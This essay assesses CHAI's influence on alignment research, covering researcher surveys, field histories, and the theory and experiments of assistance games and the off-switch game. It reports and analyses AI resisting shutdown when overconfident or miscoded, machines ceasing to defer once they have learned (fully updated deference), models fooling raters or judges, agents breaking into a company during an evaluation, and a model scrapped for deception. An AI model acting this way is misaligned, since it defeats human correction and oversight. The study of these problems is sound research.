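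Conferences have made more room for alignment research. ICLR asks authors to choose a subject area when they submit a paper. One option for the 2024 conference was "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". For 2025 the organizers rewrote it and put "alignment" first. AAAI, another large conference, had a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023 and one on AI alignment in 2025. Organizers use these labels to match papers with reviewers, so an alignment paper is less likely to get a reviewer who has never heard of the problem.

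However, the word "alignment" covers more than it used to. Many papers that now count as alignment are about getting chatbots to follow instructions better, which companies would want even if nobody worried about losing control of AI.

Governments have since begun funding this work too. In early 2023 the National Science Foundation opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million program for university research on systems that have to work safely. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million for researchers in universities and elsewhere. Hiring committees value grants from national agencies, and professors can apply for them without having connections to philanthropists.

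Neither program was purely a decision by public officials, since Open Philanthropy paid for about a quarter of the American one, and companies and charities contributed to the British one. The American program was probably in preparation before ChatGPT's release, because the agency published its call for proposals only about three months later. Open Philanthropy may therefore have done as much for the field's legitimacy by approaching the agency as it did by paying to create CHAI.

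### Most of the recorded change came before ChatGPT

The share of researchers who wanted safety to have higher priority rose by 25 percentage points between 2016 and 2024. The first 22 points came by summer 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. If the 2019 survey is comparable, the first 21 had come by fall 2019, before GPT-3, the first language model that impressed a wide audience.

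*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reasonably warns that different definitions of safety may explain part of the gap between its figure and the one from 2016. But AI Impacts got almost the same figure as the paper three years later using its original question, so the definition probably didn't matter much, unless opinion dipped and recovered in between.

ChatGPT did change some of the answers. Respondents also estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which they thought this had a 50% chance of happening was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in 2022, but it fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The surveys could therefore detect a sudden change in opinion, and they showed one about timelines but not about the priority of safety.

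The question asks whether people want more or less safety research than there is now, and the amount was growing. Suppose safety was 2% of AI research in 2022 and 4% in 2024. A person who answered "more" both times wanted more than 2% the first time and more than 4% the second. Answers can therefore stay the same while the amount of safety research people want rises, so ChatGPT may have had a larger effect than the table suggests.

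Fear of extinction doesn't explain the early rise very well either. Researchers became much more supportive of safety work, but the median respondent's estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. This fits Russell's hope that safety would come to seem like a normal part of good engineering. It also fits a growing concern about biased or unreliable systems, which had little to do with him.

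The timing rules out ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 as causes of the main shift, but CHAI remains one of the possible causes. If most of the change had happened by fall 2019, though, it came too early for some of the center's best-known efforts to have caused it. Russell's *Human Compatible* came out that October, while the survey was finishing, and the edition of his textbook with the new material followed in 2020. The center's workshop had grown to only 90 people, whereas a rise of 21 points among the roughly 3,000 authors who were sent the 2019 survey would mean that over 600 people had changed their minds or that newcomers had arrived with different views.

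CHAI could have reached so many people only indirectly, through papers, talks and conversations. Russell himself is a more plausible influence than the center, as he is for its earliest students. In 2016, AI Impacts quoted an argument he had published in 2014, and he was already well known enough for the organizers to build three questions around it.

### Other events that could have changed opinion

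Each event below could have made researchers more favorable to safety work. The last column gives the first survey in the table above that was late enough for the event to have affected its answers.

| Date | Event | First survey it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 2019 |
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind safety researchers publish a joint method for learning from human feedback | 2019 |
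| February 2018 | A new conference on fairness, accountability and transparency meets for the first time | 2019 |
| February 2019 | OpenAI at first withholds the full GPT-2 language model, citing possible misuse | 2019 |
| Mid-2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 | 2022 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 2023 |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google and warns about AI; hundreds of experts sign a statement on extinction | 2023 |
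| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation | None |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is probably the strongest alternative to CHAI as an explanation for the early change in research norms. It turned worries about advanced AI into problems that a machine learning student could test, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases. Several of the researchers who wrote it worked for companies well known to ambitious students. Those companies' safety teams also offered well-paid jobs that didn't depend on the approval of skeptical hiring committees.

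Fairness research gave people a different reason to support safety. A researcher who had seen evidence that a face recognition system failed more often on darker skin could want more work on the harms of AI without believing in superintelligence. Much of that concern would have counted as support for safety under the surveys' broad definition.

The public warnings came later. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes the May 2023 statement, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a national poll that July, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement. Presumably very few of them had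 heard of CHAI, so people could reach this view without academic help.

But the rival causes aren't entirely separate from the center. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the statement, is run by Dan Hendrycks, a CHAI graduate. CHAI deserves part of the credit for the statement's effect only if his training there made the statement more likely or better. Listing such events as alternatives to academic training therefore risks counting the center's own results against it.

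Researchers' opinions after the incidents of 2026 are mostly unknown. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran from October 1 to 9. Almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced development. In a December 2024 survey, 34% preferred slower progress. The difference could be due to chance because so few researchers responded, and the two surveys also recruited participants differently.

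### Bioethics and molecular nanotechnology

Other disciplines have more complete histories to compare against. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at how several young fields grew, including some that philanthropists had tried to build. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he concluded that the obvious methods have mostly been tried and often work. For an academic field, these include workshops, fellowships, professorships and centers. Neither his conclusion nor the funder's earlier praise of academic centers gives a success rate.

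Bioethics is one of the successes. In the 1960s doctors faced new questions about who should get scarce kidney machines and when a patient on a ventilator was dead. A philosopher and a psychiatrist founded the Hastings Center in New York in 1969, and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in 1971 with money from the Kennedy family's foundation. These centers gave people from philosophy, law, theology and medicine a place to work on the same problems, and they helped produce journals, textbooks and trained specialists.

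Then in 1972 newspapers revealed the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that created a national commission on research ethics and led to mandatory review boards for federally funded studies on people. Universities and hospitals now needed people who understood research ethics. The centers had some ready, but the scandal and the law created most of the demand.

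This history supports Critch's argument that research done in advance can make a law practical. It also shows why centers are hard to evaluate. Bioethics might have remained a small specialty without Tuskegee, and the law might have worked less well without the centers. When a result needed both, there is no good way to say what percentage of it each one caused.

Molecular nanotechnology went badly. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, and warned that some might copy themselves out of control. The book won him a large popular audience and devoted supporters, but many chemists came to regard the idea as fantasy. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, publicly attacked its feasibility. When the US government began spending heavily on nanotechnology in the 2000s, most of the money went to materials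 science and chemistry rather than to Drexler's machines.

Muehlhauser saw a similar pattern in molecular nanotechnology and in cryonics, the practice of freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them. Advocates in both fields sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they often dismissed the scientists closest to the subject. Those scientists resented the attention and avoided the fields, and young researchers who wanted a career then had to avoid them too.

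CHAI criticized AI research from inside the field and published technical papers at its main conferences. If alignment's only public advocates had been outsiders making alarming predictions, there could plausibly have been a hostile split like the one in nanotechnology. Preventing that split may be among the center's most useful contributions, but nobody can observe what would have happened without CHAI. Researchers at Google and OpenAI were also making the subject technically respectable by 2016.

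Nanotechnology is also a warning that a label can gain acceptance without the idea behind it. The word became respectable and research under that name attracted billions of dollars, but the idea that had made it famous stayed on the margins.

### What people could say openly in 2026

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in a 1965 essay, but for most of the time since then, computer scientists concerned about their careers found it awkward to discuss. By September 2026, researchers could name the idea in a paper's title. Academics and laboratory scientists released *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* through the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites both Good's essay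 and the new paper, alongside ordinary company documents on AI risk.

The paper is good evidence that its authors didn't expect the topic to ruin their reputations. It is weaker evidence about the norms of machine learning, because it appeared in a policy institute's working paper series and didn't have to pass conference review. The idea has also become easier to discuss because companies began using AI to do part of their own research, which made it a practical question where this might lead. This reason has little to do with professors.

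In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. An employee who signs such a letter risks annoying a manager rather than a peer reviewer, so the letter is stronger evidence of what people can say inside companies than of academic legitimacy. It would still support CHAI's case if many signatories had learned to take the subject seriously at a university. Comparing their names with academic centers' doctoral records would be an easy way to check.

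Individuals have also become blunter. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method later used for ChatGPT, warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), who has worked on safety at OpenAI, at DeepMind and for the British government, gave about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes growing alarm inside the industry after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Christiano, Irving and Coxon all made their names at or near AI laboratories, and they were responding to the systems they saw there.

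Academic standing is more visible in formal statements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) has a steering committee of 14 members, eight of them from universities or university-linked institutes. The eight include Russell and his Berkeley colleague Dawn Song, who serve alongside Chinese research leaders and representatives of a Singaporean government agency and the AI companies' industry association. Governments that want advice on a disputed subject tend to look for professors, who have less to gain from the answer than companies do. The subject's legitimacy and the professors' prestige probably reinforced each other here.

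### How to isolate a center's contribution

The surveys capture each group of respondents at a single point in time, so they can't show who changed their mind or whom they had been talking to. A better study would follow the same researchers for several years and record whether they had taken a course, written a paper or shared a department with someone from CHAI. It would need to start before that contact, because people already interested in alignment are more likely to seek out the center.

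Faculty hiring could provide a fairer comparison. Suppose two similar departments each want to hire the same CHAI graduate, and only one succeeds. Researchers could then compare the share of doctoral theses on alignment in both departments before and after. With invented numbers, the share might rise from 1% to 6% where the graduate went and from 1% to 4% at the other department:

effect of the hire = (6 − 1) − (4 − 1) = 2 percentage points

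The 3-point rise in the second department represents the effect of everything that influenced both departments, such as ChatGPT. The method would miss any influence that CHAI's papers had on both departments, so it would measure the effect of a person trained at CHAI rather than the effect of the whole center. It would also need many pairs of departments, but CHAI has produced only a handful of professors.

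A workshop's effect is easier to test. CHAI could identify 200 suitable newcomers, choose 100 at random to invite, and compare the two groups' publications three years later. This would give outsiders evidence they could check, instead of participants' own reports of how much they had changed.

Peer review is the most direct measure of alignment research's legitimacy. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so anyone could compare the scores of alignment papers with those of other papers from year to year. A shrinking gap would be evidence that norms are changing, although the alignment papers might have improved instead. To link the change to a center, ICLR's organizers could use their confidential records to check whether reviewers who had studied or worked with the center's members gave alignment papers higher scores than other reviewers of the same papers did.

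## Whether the field adopted CHAI's own technical proposal

Besides taking safety seriously, CHAI wanted AI researchers to replace the standard model with assistance games, but the field has not done so. Companies train language models on people's judgments, which overlaps with CHAI's idea, but they generally leave out the uncertainty that was supposed to make a machine accept correction.

### How an assistance game works

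The idea grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers what they seem to want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in this approach. First, a robot that watches people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare supplies are.

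Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot. It has six parts:

- a set of states the world can be in, S
- a set of actions for each player, Aᴴ for the human and Aᴿ for the robot
- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where the parameters θ describe what the human wants
- a probability distribution P₀ over starting states and values of θ, which both players know
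- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards

At the start, chance picks a state and a value of θ, and only the human sees θ. On each turn both players see the state, choose an action and earn the same reward. The best pair of strategies is the one that maximizes the expected total:

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

Because the players share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, though no rule requires either. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human can make two items, and then the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

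Suppose a paperclip is worth θ = 0.52 to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, or 0.48. The robot starts out considering every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the human ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot can conclude only that θ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that expects her to be teaching it infers that she is almost indifferent. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

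Games in which players have private information are usually extremely hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors proved that this game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, and that the robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ. But the number of hidden possibilities is still the number of states times the number of possible goals, which is manageable for 20 goals but not for every goal a person might have.

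### Why uncertainty protects the off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the same approach to study shutdown. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act immediately, which yields E[U], the average value of U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

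If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, waiting yields E[π(U) × U]. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between this and its best alternative:

incentive = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A human who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so a robot that waits for the human's decision gets U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. Waiting is therefore never worse than always acting or always switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

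For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. The robot's options are:

- acting: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−15) = 2.5
- switching off: 0
- deferring to a human who judges correctly: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The 4.5 that the robot gains by deferring comes entirely from the bad cases that the human prevents.

Humans make mistakes, though. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields:

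0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−15) × e = 7 − 11.5e

This is more than 2.5 only when e is below about 0.39, so it is still worth asking a human who is wrong a third of the time, but not one who is wrong half the time.

Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors used a more realistic model, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β means a more erratic human. In this model too, the robot may do better by ignoring a person who is unreliable enough. The paper argues that this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

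A machine built on the standard model has no such reason to wait. If it is certain that its action is good, it gains nothing from human oversight, and any chance of a mistaken shutdown gives it an incentive to disable the switch. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want can't propose anything useful. In the paper's simulations, excessive uncertainty made the machine less valuable, and the loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from.

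### What happens when the machine is wrong or certain

The off-switch result assumes that the robot's probabilities are right. Keeping the payoffs at +10 and −15 while changing the probability that the action is good shows how much the result depends on this assumption.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate below which deferring is better |
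|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 39% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 9.975 | 9.99 | 0.15% |

Suppose the true probability is 70%, but a faulty prior, the robot's starting set of beliefs, has led it to 99.9%. Applying the theory correctly to that wrong estimate, the robot calculates that a human who errs only 5% of the time is too unreliable to consult. It acts without asking, and people get 2.5 on average when they could have had about 6.4.

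*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examined a mistake in the reward function itself. MIRI, which had its own approach to the shutdown problem, supported the research. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. One time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates +54 where the true value is −50. The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because it looks better than the safe one in both cases.

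The faulty robot meets the bad case 5% of the time, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, she would do better not to use the robot. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The robot treats an order to stop as evidence about θ, but it calculates that continuing is good for every possible θ.

Carey then tried several repairs. If programmers hard-wire the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action, shut down any robot that disobeys, and gain 0.9 on average. But this fails if the robot can avoid situations where the switch works. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down when that benefits nobody. Giving the robot exactly the reward it would have received by continuing removes its reason to disobey the switch, but even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch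 altogether brings the problem back.

Another objection applies even if the programmers make no obvious error. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a human telling a machine to allow shutdown because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. But the machine may do better by staying on, learning what people know by observing them, and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, it has no further reason to defer.

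The machine could also be uncertain about the wrong things. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which explains the dispute between MIRI and CHAI for general readers, gives the example of an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The system has a reason to ask people about the color because it is unsure which one they prefer, but it has no doubt that they want paperclips.

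One reply is that a machine that has really learned what people want does no harm by carrying on. This is true, but people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the learning has gone wrong. The disagreement therefore depends on whether designers can include every goal that matters in the machine's prior and give it a good enough model of how human behavior reflects those goals. If they can, the machine's uncertainty about what people want can largely replace a shutdown mechanism; otherwise, they need a separate mechanism that works even when the machine is confidently mistaken.

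CHAI's researchers acknowledged this weakness. "The Off-Switch Game" noted that if the robot had other ways to learn about the objective, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. In 2020 Russell called the result a "partial solution". He conceded that a machine with a wrong prior could wrongly believe it knew human preferences perfectly and then resist shutdown. He still thought the work had made the problem easier to discuss, because other researchers could say which assumptions they rejected.

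Later researchers have taken the same approach. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine playing an assistance game will obey shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows everything the human has observed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. In that model, uncertainty isn't always enough. The model assumes that both sides know the prior, which the paper describes as unlikely in real applications.

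Researchers haven't settled which shutdown behavior they want. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes judging a machine's response to a shutdown request according to the circumstances. The example of the toddler in the car supports this change, because an off switch is useful only if the person using it can judge when to press it. The paper also drops an earlier requirement that a machine never cause a shutdown request, since people may want a machine to encourage its own shutdown when continuing would be catastrophic.

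These objections show that an assistance game can't replace a reliable off switch, but not that a fixed objective is safer, since a machine that is certain of a wrong objective has even less reason to accept correction. Still, CHAI's guarantees depend on assumptions that a company can't check for a general-purpose assistant.

### From 20 goals to a Minecraft house

Russell's condition for the field to switch was convincing evidence that the new model worked in practice. This was hard to meet because most existing methods assume a known objective. He wrote that researchers would have to rebuild search, game-playing, planning and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). They would also need an efficient way for people to give a machine partial information about their preferences.

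For years, researchers could solve only toy versions of assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced an exact method that was exponentially faster than the previous one and didn't require the human to be perfectly rational. But the games in earlier work still had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid.

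The strongest known test uses a much larger game. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a person construct a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. The building area is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten block types and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human can see the blueprint, so the assistant has to infer the design from what the human builds. It earns a point for each correct block it places or removes and loses one for each mistake.

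They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An assistant trained with PPO could easily build a house when it knew the design, but was almost no help when it didn't. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lowered its score, so it learned to do very little. They got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

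AssistanceZero separates estimating the goal from choosing actions. Its neural network estimates which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. AssistanceZero then searches through possible sequences of moves, much as a Go program does, using those estimates in place of the rewards it can't observe.

The assistant also needed a simulated human to practice with. Five people built houses in 18 recorded sessions, and an experienced player helped in half of the sessions. A model that only imitated these people predicted their moves well but built too slowly, finishing about 41% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. Adding planning to the imitation model raised the completed share to 75%.

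The researchers then compared assistants on houses that had not appeared in training. The two simulated builders in the table work at different speeds, so only rows with the same builder are comparable.

| Simulated builder | Assistant | House completed | Builder's block actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
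| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Pretrained to predict the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and planning | Fine-tuned on an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

With the better simulated builder, AssistanceZero reduced the builder's work by about 27%. The apparent gain in the share of the house completed is less certain because AssistanceZero's margin of error overlaps with those of the other assistants.

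Real people also found AssistanceZero helpful. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, often removing other misplaced blocks after someone removed one or two.

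This is good evidence that people can solve assistance games far larger than those of 2018. It is weaker evidence for replacing the way companies train language models. The pretrained and fine-tuned assistants imitate only the early stages of that process. The researchers left out the last stage, in which a model learns from people's ratings, because they said a rater would struggle to judge a single move, such as a step to the left, on its own. That is reasonable, but it means they didn't test their method against the main alternative.

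The setup was also unusually favorable because the training program could score every block against the blueprint, whereas no such reference exists for what a person wants from a general assistant. The game had no off switch, so the experiment tested whether uncertainty makes a machine more helpful, but not whether it makes one accept shutdown.

The eight authors, including Russell and Dragan, were all at Berkeley, and part of their funding came from Open Philanthropy's grant to CHAI, so the paper doesn't show that anyone outside the center had adopted the method. Nine years after the first paper, it describes assistance games as still "poorly studied" as a way to train AI assistants. The fourth edition of Russell's textbook had taught the idea for five of those years.

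Two papers from July 2026 made theoretical progress. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly and must learn how to communicate. It gives efficient algorithms that guarantee, in the long run, about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best achievable result. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more, unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant could still do much better on ordinary tasks.

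*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds exact solutions for games in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. The paper describes the general problem as still too hard to solve while a robot is operating. Many useful tasks might meet the single-step condition, such as learning from one gesture which cup a person wants. A long software project would not, because the customer's wishes become clear gradually and may change.

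Laidlaw and his coauthors sketched a version for language models. The messages in a conversation would be the moves, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. No well-known follow-up has carried out this plan at the scale of a commercial model, which is where the evidence Russell asked for in 2020 would matter most to companies.

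### What feedback training shares with an assistance game

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare pairs of answers, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In some versions, another AI system makes the comparisons, often by following written principles.

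The usual formula for these comparisons is:

probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward model's score. If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula predicts people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The formula is the off-switch paper's model of a fallible human, with β set to 1 and the value of switching off replaced by the other answer's score. Both methods treat a person's choice as noisy evidence of something the machine can't observe directly.

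They differ in what the machine does with that evidence.

| | Assistance game | Training from feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Person's role | Another player, who can teach and correct | A rater outside the task |
| What earns reward | Achieving the person's actual goal | A predicted rating |
| Uncertainty about the goal | Explicit, and it affects each decision | Usually reduced to a single score |
| When learning about preferences takes place | During use | Mostly before release |

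The reward is the most important difference for safety. If raters can't tell that an answer is wrong, the model can earn a high score by sounding convincing. In an assistance game, the mistake still lowers the machine's reward, because that reward depends on the real goal. But calculating the reward requires some way to measure the real goal. The language-model plan uses an AI judge that can see the task description, so much of the problem would return if a model learned to fool the judge.

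A chatbot trained on feedback can still ask questions and respond to corrections during a conversation. Developers can reward both behaviors, and a model can pick up others from human-written text. But a model that behaves cautiously in familiar conversations won't necessarily defer when the stakes are high. The off-switch theorem does guarantee deference if its assumptions hold. Much recent training is even further from CHAI's idea, because developers reward models for passing automatic tests in coding and mathematics. The objective is then fixed and fully specified, as in the standard model.

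Neither approach has a good way to decide whose preferences count. Raters disagree, and a reward model tends to blend their opinions into one score. Russell acknowledged that the basic assistance game represented humanity as a single player. He told ERR Novaator that when a machine lacks information, it should act in the interests of all humanity, not just its user. However, the basic game has no rule for combining those interests.

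Both approaches can also go wrong by changing what people want. Feedback training can reward flattery. Russell warned in a 2020 report that the first version of CHAI's model assumed people's preferences were stable, and that a machine built on it might freely alter them, since simpler wishes are easier to satisfy.

### Did CHAI inspire feedback training?

The timing makes it possible that CHAI influenced feedback training. The first assistance-game paper came out in June 2016, a year before OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published their joint method for learning from human feedback. CHAI and the AI laboratories also had people in common. Pieter Abbeel, one of CHAI's founding professors, listed both Berkeley and OpenAI as his affiliations on the off-switch paper, and several CHAI graduates later joined AI laboratories.

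However, shared staff and similar dates don't show that one idea produced the other. Both methods borrow from older work. Laidlaw and colleagues trace the formula for noisy human choices to the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 work. Russell was writing about inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and Abbeel had used it to teach machines from demonstrations by 2004. If Berkeley influenced feedback training, it may have done so through this earlier research, before CHAI existed.

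Even the assistance game has other precursors. In 2014, Alan Fern and his coauthors published a model of a digital assistant that infers a user's hidden goal. Hadfield-Menell's main change was to treat the human as a player who might choose to teach the assistant.

CHAI hasn't clearly claimed credit for feedback training either. Russell's 2020 report lists the center's contributions at length but doesn't mention any role in creating it. The report does say CHAI had shown that assistance games could describe many methods developed by other groups. This doesn't show that CHAI influenced those methods, because a general theory can describe a method whose inventors never read it.

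A primary source could settle whether CHAI inspired feedback training. The method's developers might say in an interview or a paper that assistance games changed their design, or internal documents might show them adapting one. Without such a source, the influence is unproven, though it could still be real, because researchers don't always cite a conversation or talk that gave them an idea.

### Russell's verdict in 2026

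Russell doesn't treat current training as a partial success for his ideas. Mint (2026) reports that in February he called training language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe" and said that no amount of "papering over" would fix the problem. A paper he co-wrote proposes adding an assistance game after a model has learned from text, but if he is right, that might not be enough. He could consistently support the plan as an improvement, though it would keep the part of training he objects to most.

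He also compared AI with nuclear power. European plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million per year, he said, while some engineers at leading AI companies put the risk of human extinction at 60% or 70%. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". Dividing 70% by one in 10 million gives a factor of 7 million, and the nuclear figure is a yearly risk while the extinction figure has no stated period. A much smaller gap would still support his point, but the extinction estimates come from private conversations with engineers he didn't name.

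In October 2026 OpenAI had just scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. The Information quoted Russell's response, "I think it's about time", in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Readers could take the headline to mean that he had given up on his own research program.

InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives a fuller account of the interview that makes this unlikely. Russell said he regretted introducing the term "alignment" for AI goals in 2014 because it had led people to think the only solution was a machine that knew exactly what they wanted, which he considered unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers could align a system once and leave it to run by itself.

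He has made this argument for assistance games since 2016. It partly answers the problem of fully updated deference, because a machine with accurate beliefs would know that it still had more to learn. It doesn't address Carey's example of a faulty robot that is certain when it shouldn't be.

Russell's statements are strong evidence that he thinks the industry has rejected his approach, and the technical record supports this view. His statements also suggest that he no longer expects better research alone to change companies' methods. In September 2026 he told NDTV (*On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*) that developers should have to show that a system has the necessary safety properties before releasing it, as makers of aircraft and medicines do.

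Such a rule could increase demand for CHAI's work, but a company could meet it with any method that produced convincing evidence. Assistance games might have an advantage because they come with proofs, but so far those proofs apply to idealized players, not to a language model with millions of users.

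## How other university groups vary the approach

CHAI wants all AI researchers to give up the standard model, but most other university alignment groups seek smaller changes. Some work on game theory or experimental methods, while others focus on law, public opinion or training people for regulated industries. Each group has a different audience to convince.

### From algorithms to policy at MIT

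Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT is the group most closely related to CHAI. Hadfield-Menell, now an associate professor, led the first work on assistance games. His group works on concepts, algorithms and policies, and he also wants to design the social structures that people will need to oversee AI.

Assistance games are a small part of the Algorithmic Alignment Group's work. Its *Research* page lists 31 papers from 2022 to 2025, and only one has the term in its title. That paper studies an assistant that must work out a person's goals from conversation, without a fixed list of possible goals. Judging by their titles, about nine of the 31 concern law, policy or outside scrutiny of companies. One of these, from 2024, argues that auditors can't examine a model rigorously if they can only send it questions and read its answers. Companies and lawmakers would have to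 act on that conclusion, and a conference paper may never reach them.

Stephen Casper, the group's most prolific PhD student, co-wrote 20 of the 31 papers. He had previously worked at CHAI, according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025). He is now an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard, and his Harvard Kennedy School biography, *Stephen Casper*, states that he "never has and never will work for big tech". In an interview with Liron Shapira shortly before he started there, he supported taxes and regulation for frontier laboratories and said he would prefer less research on alignment. At Harvard he can teach future officials, whom computer science departments rarely reach, but his departure leaves a large gap in the MIT group's output.

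The group's known funding comes in small amounts and often goes to individuals. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes a grant of $30,000 over three years. Hadfield-Menell won a fellowship from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences in 2022, and Casper had one from the Future of Life Institute.

### Experiments on language models at NYU

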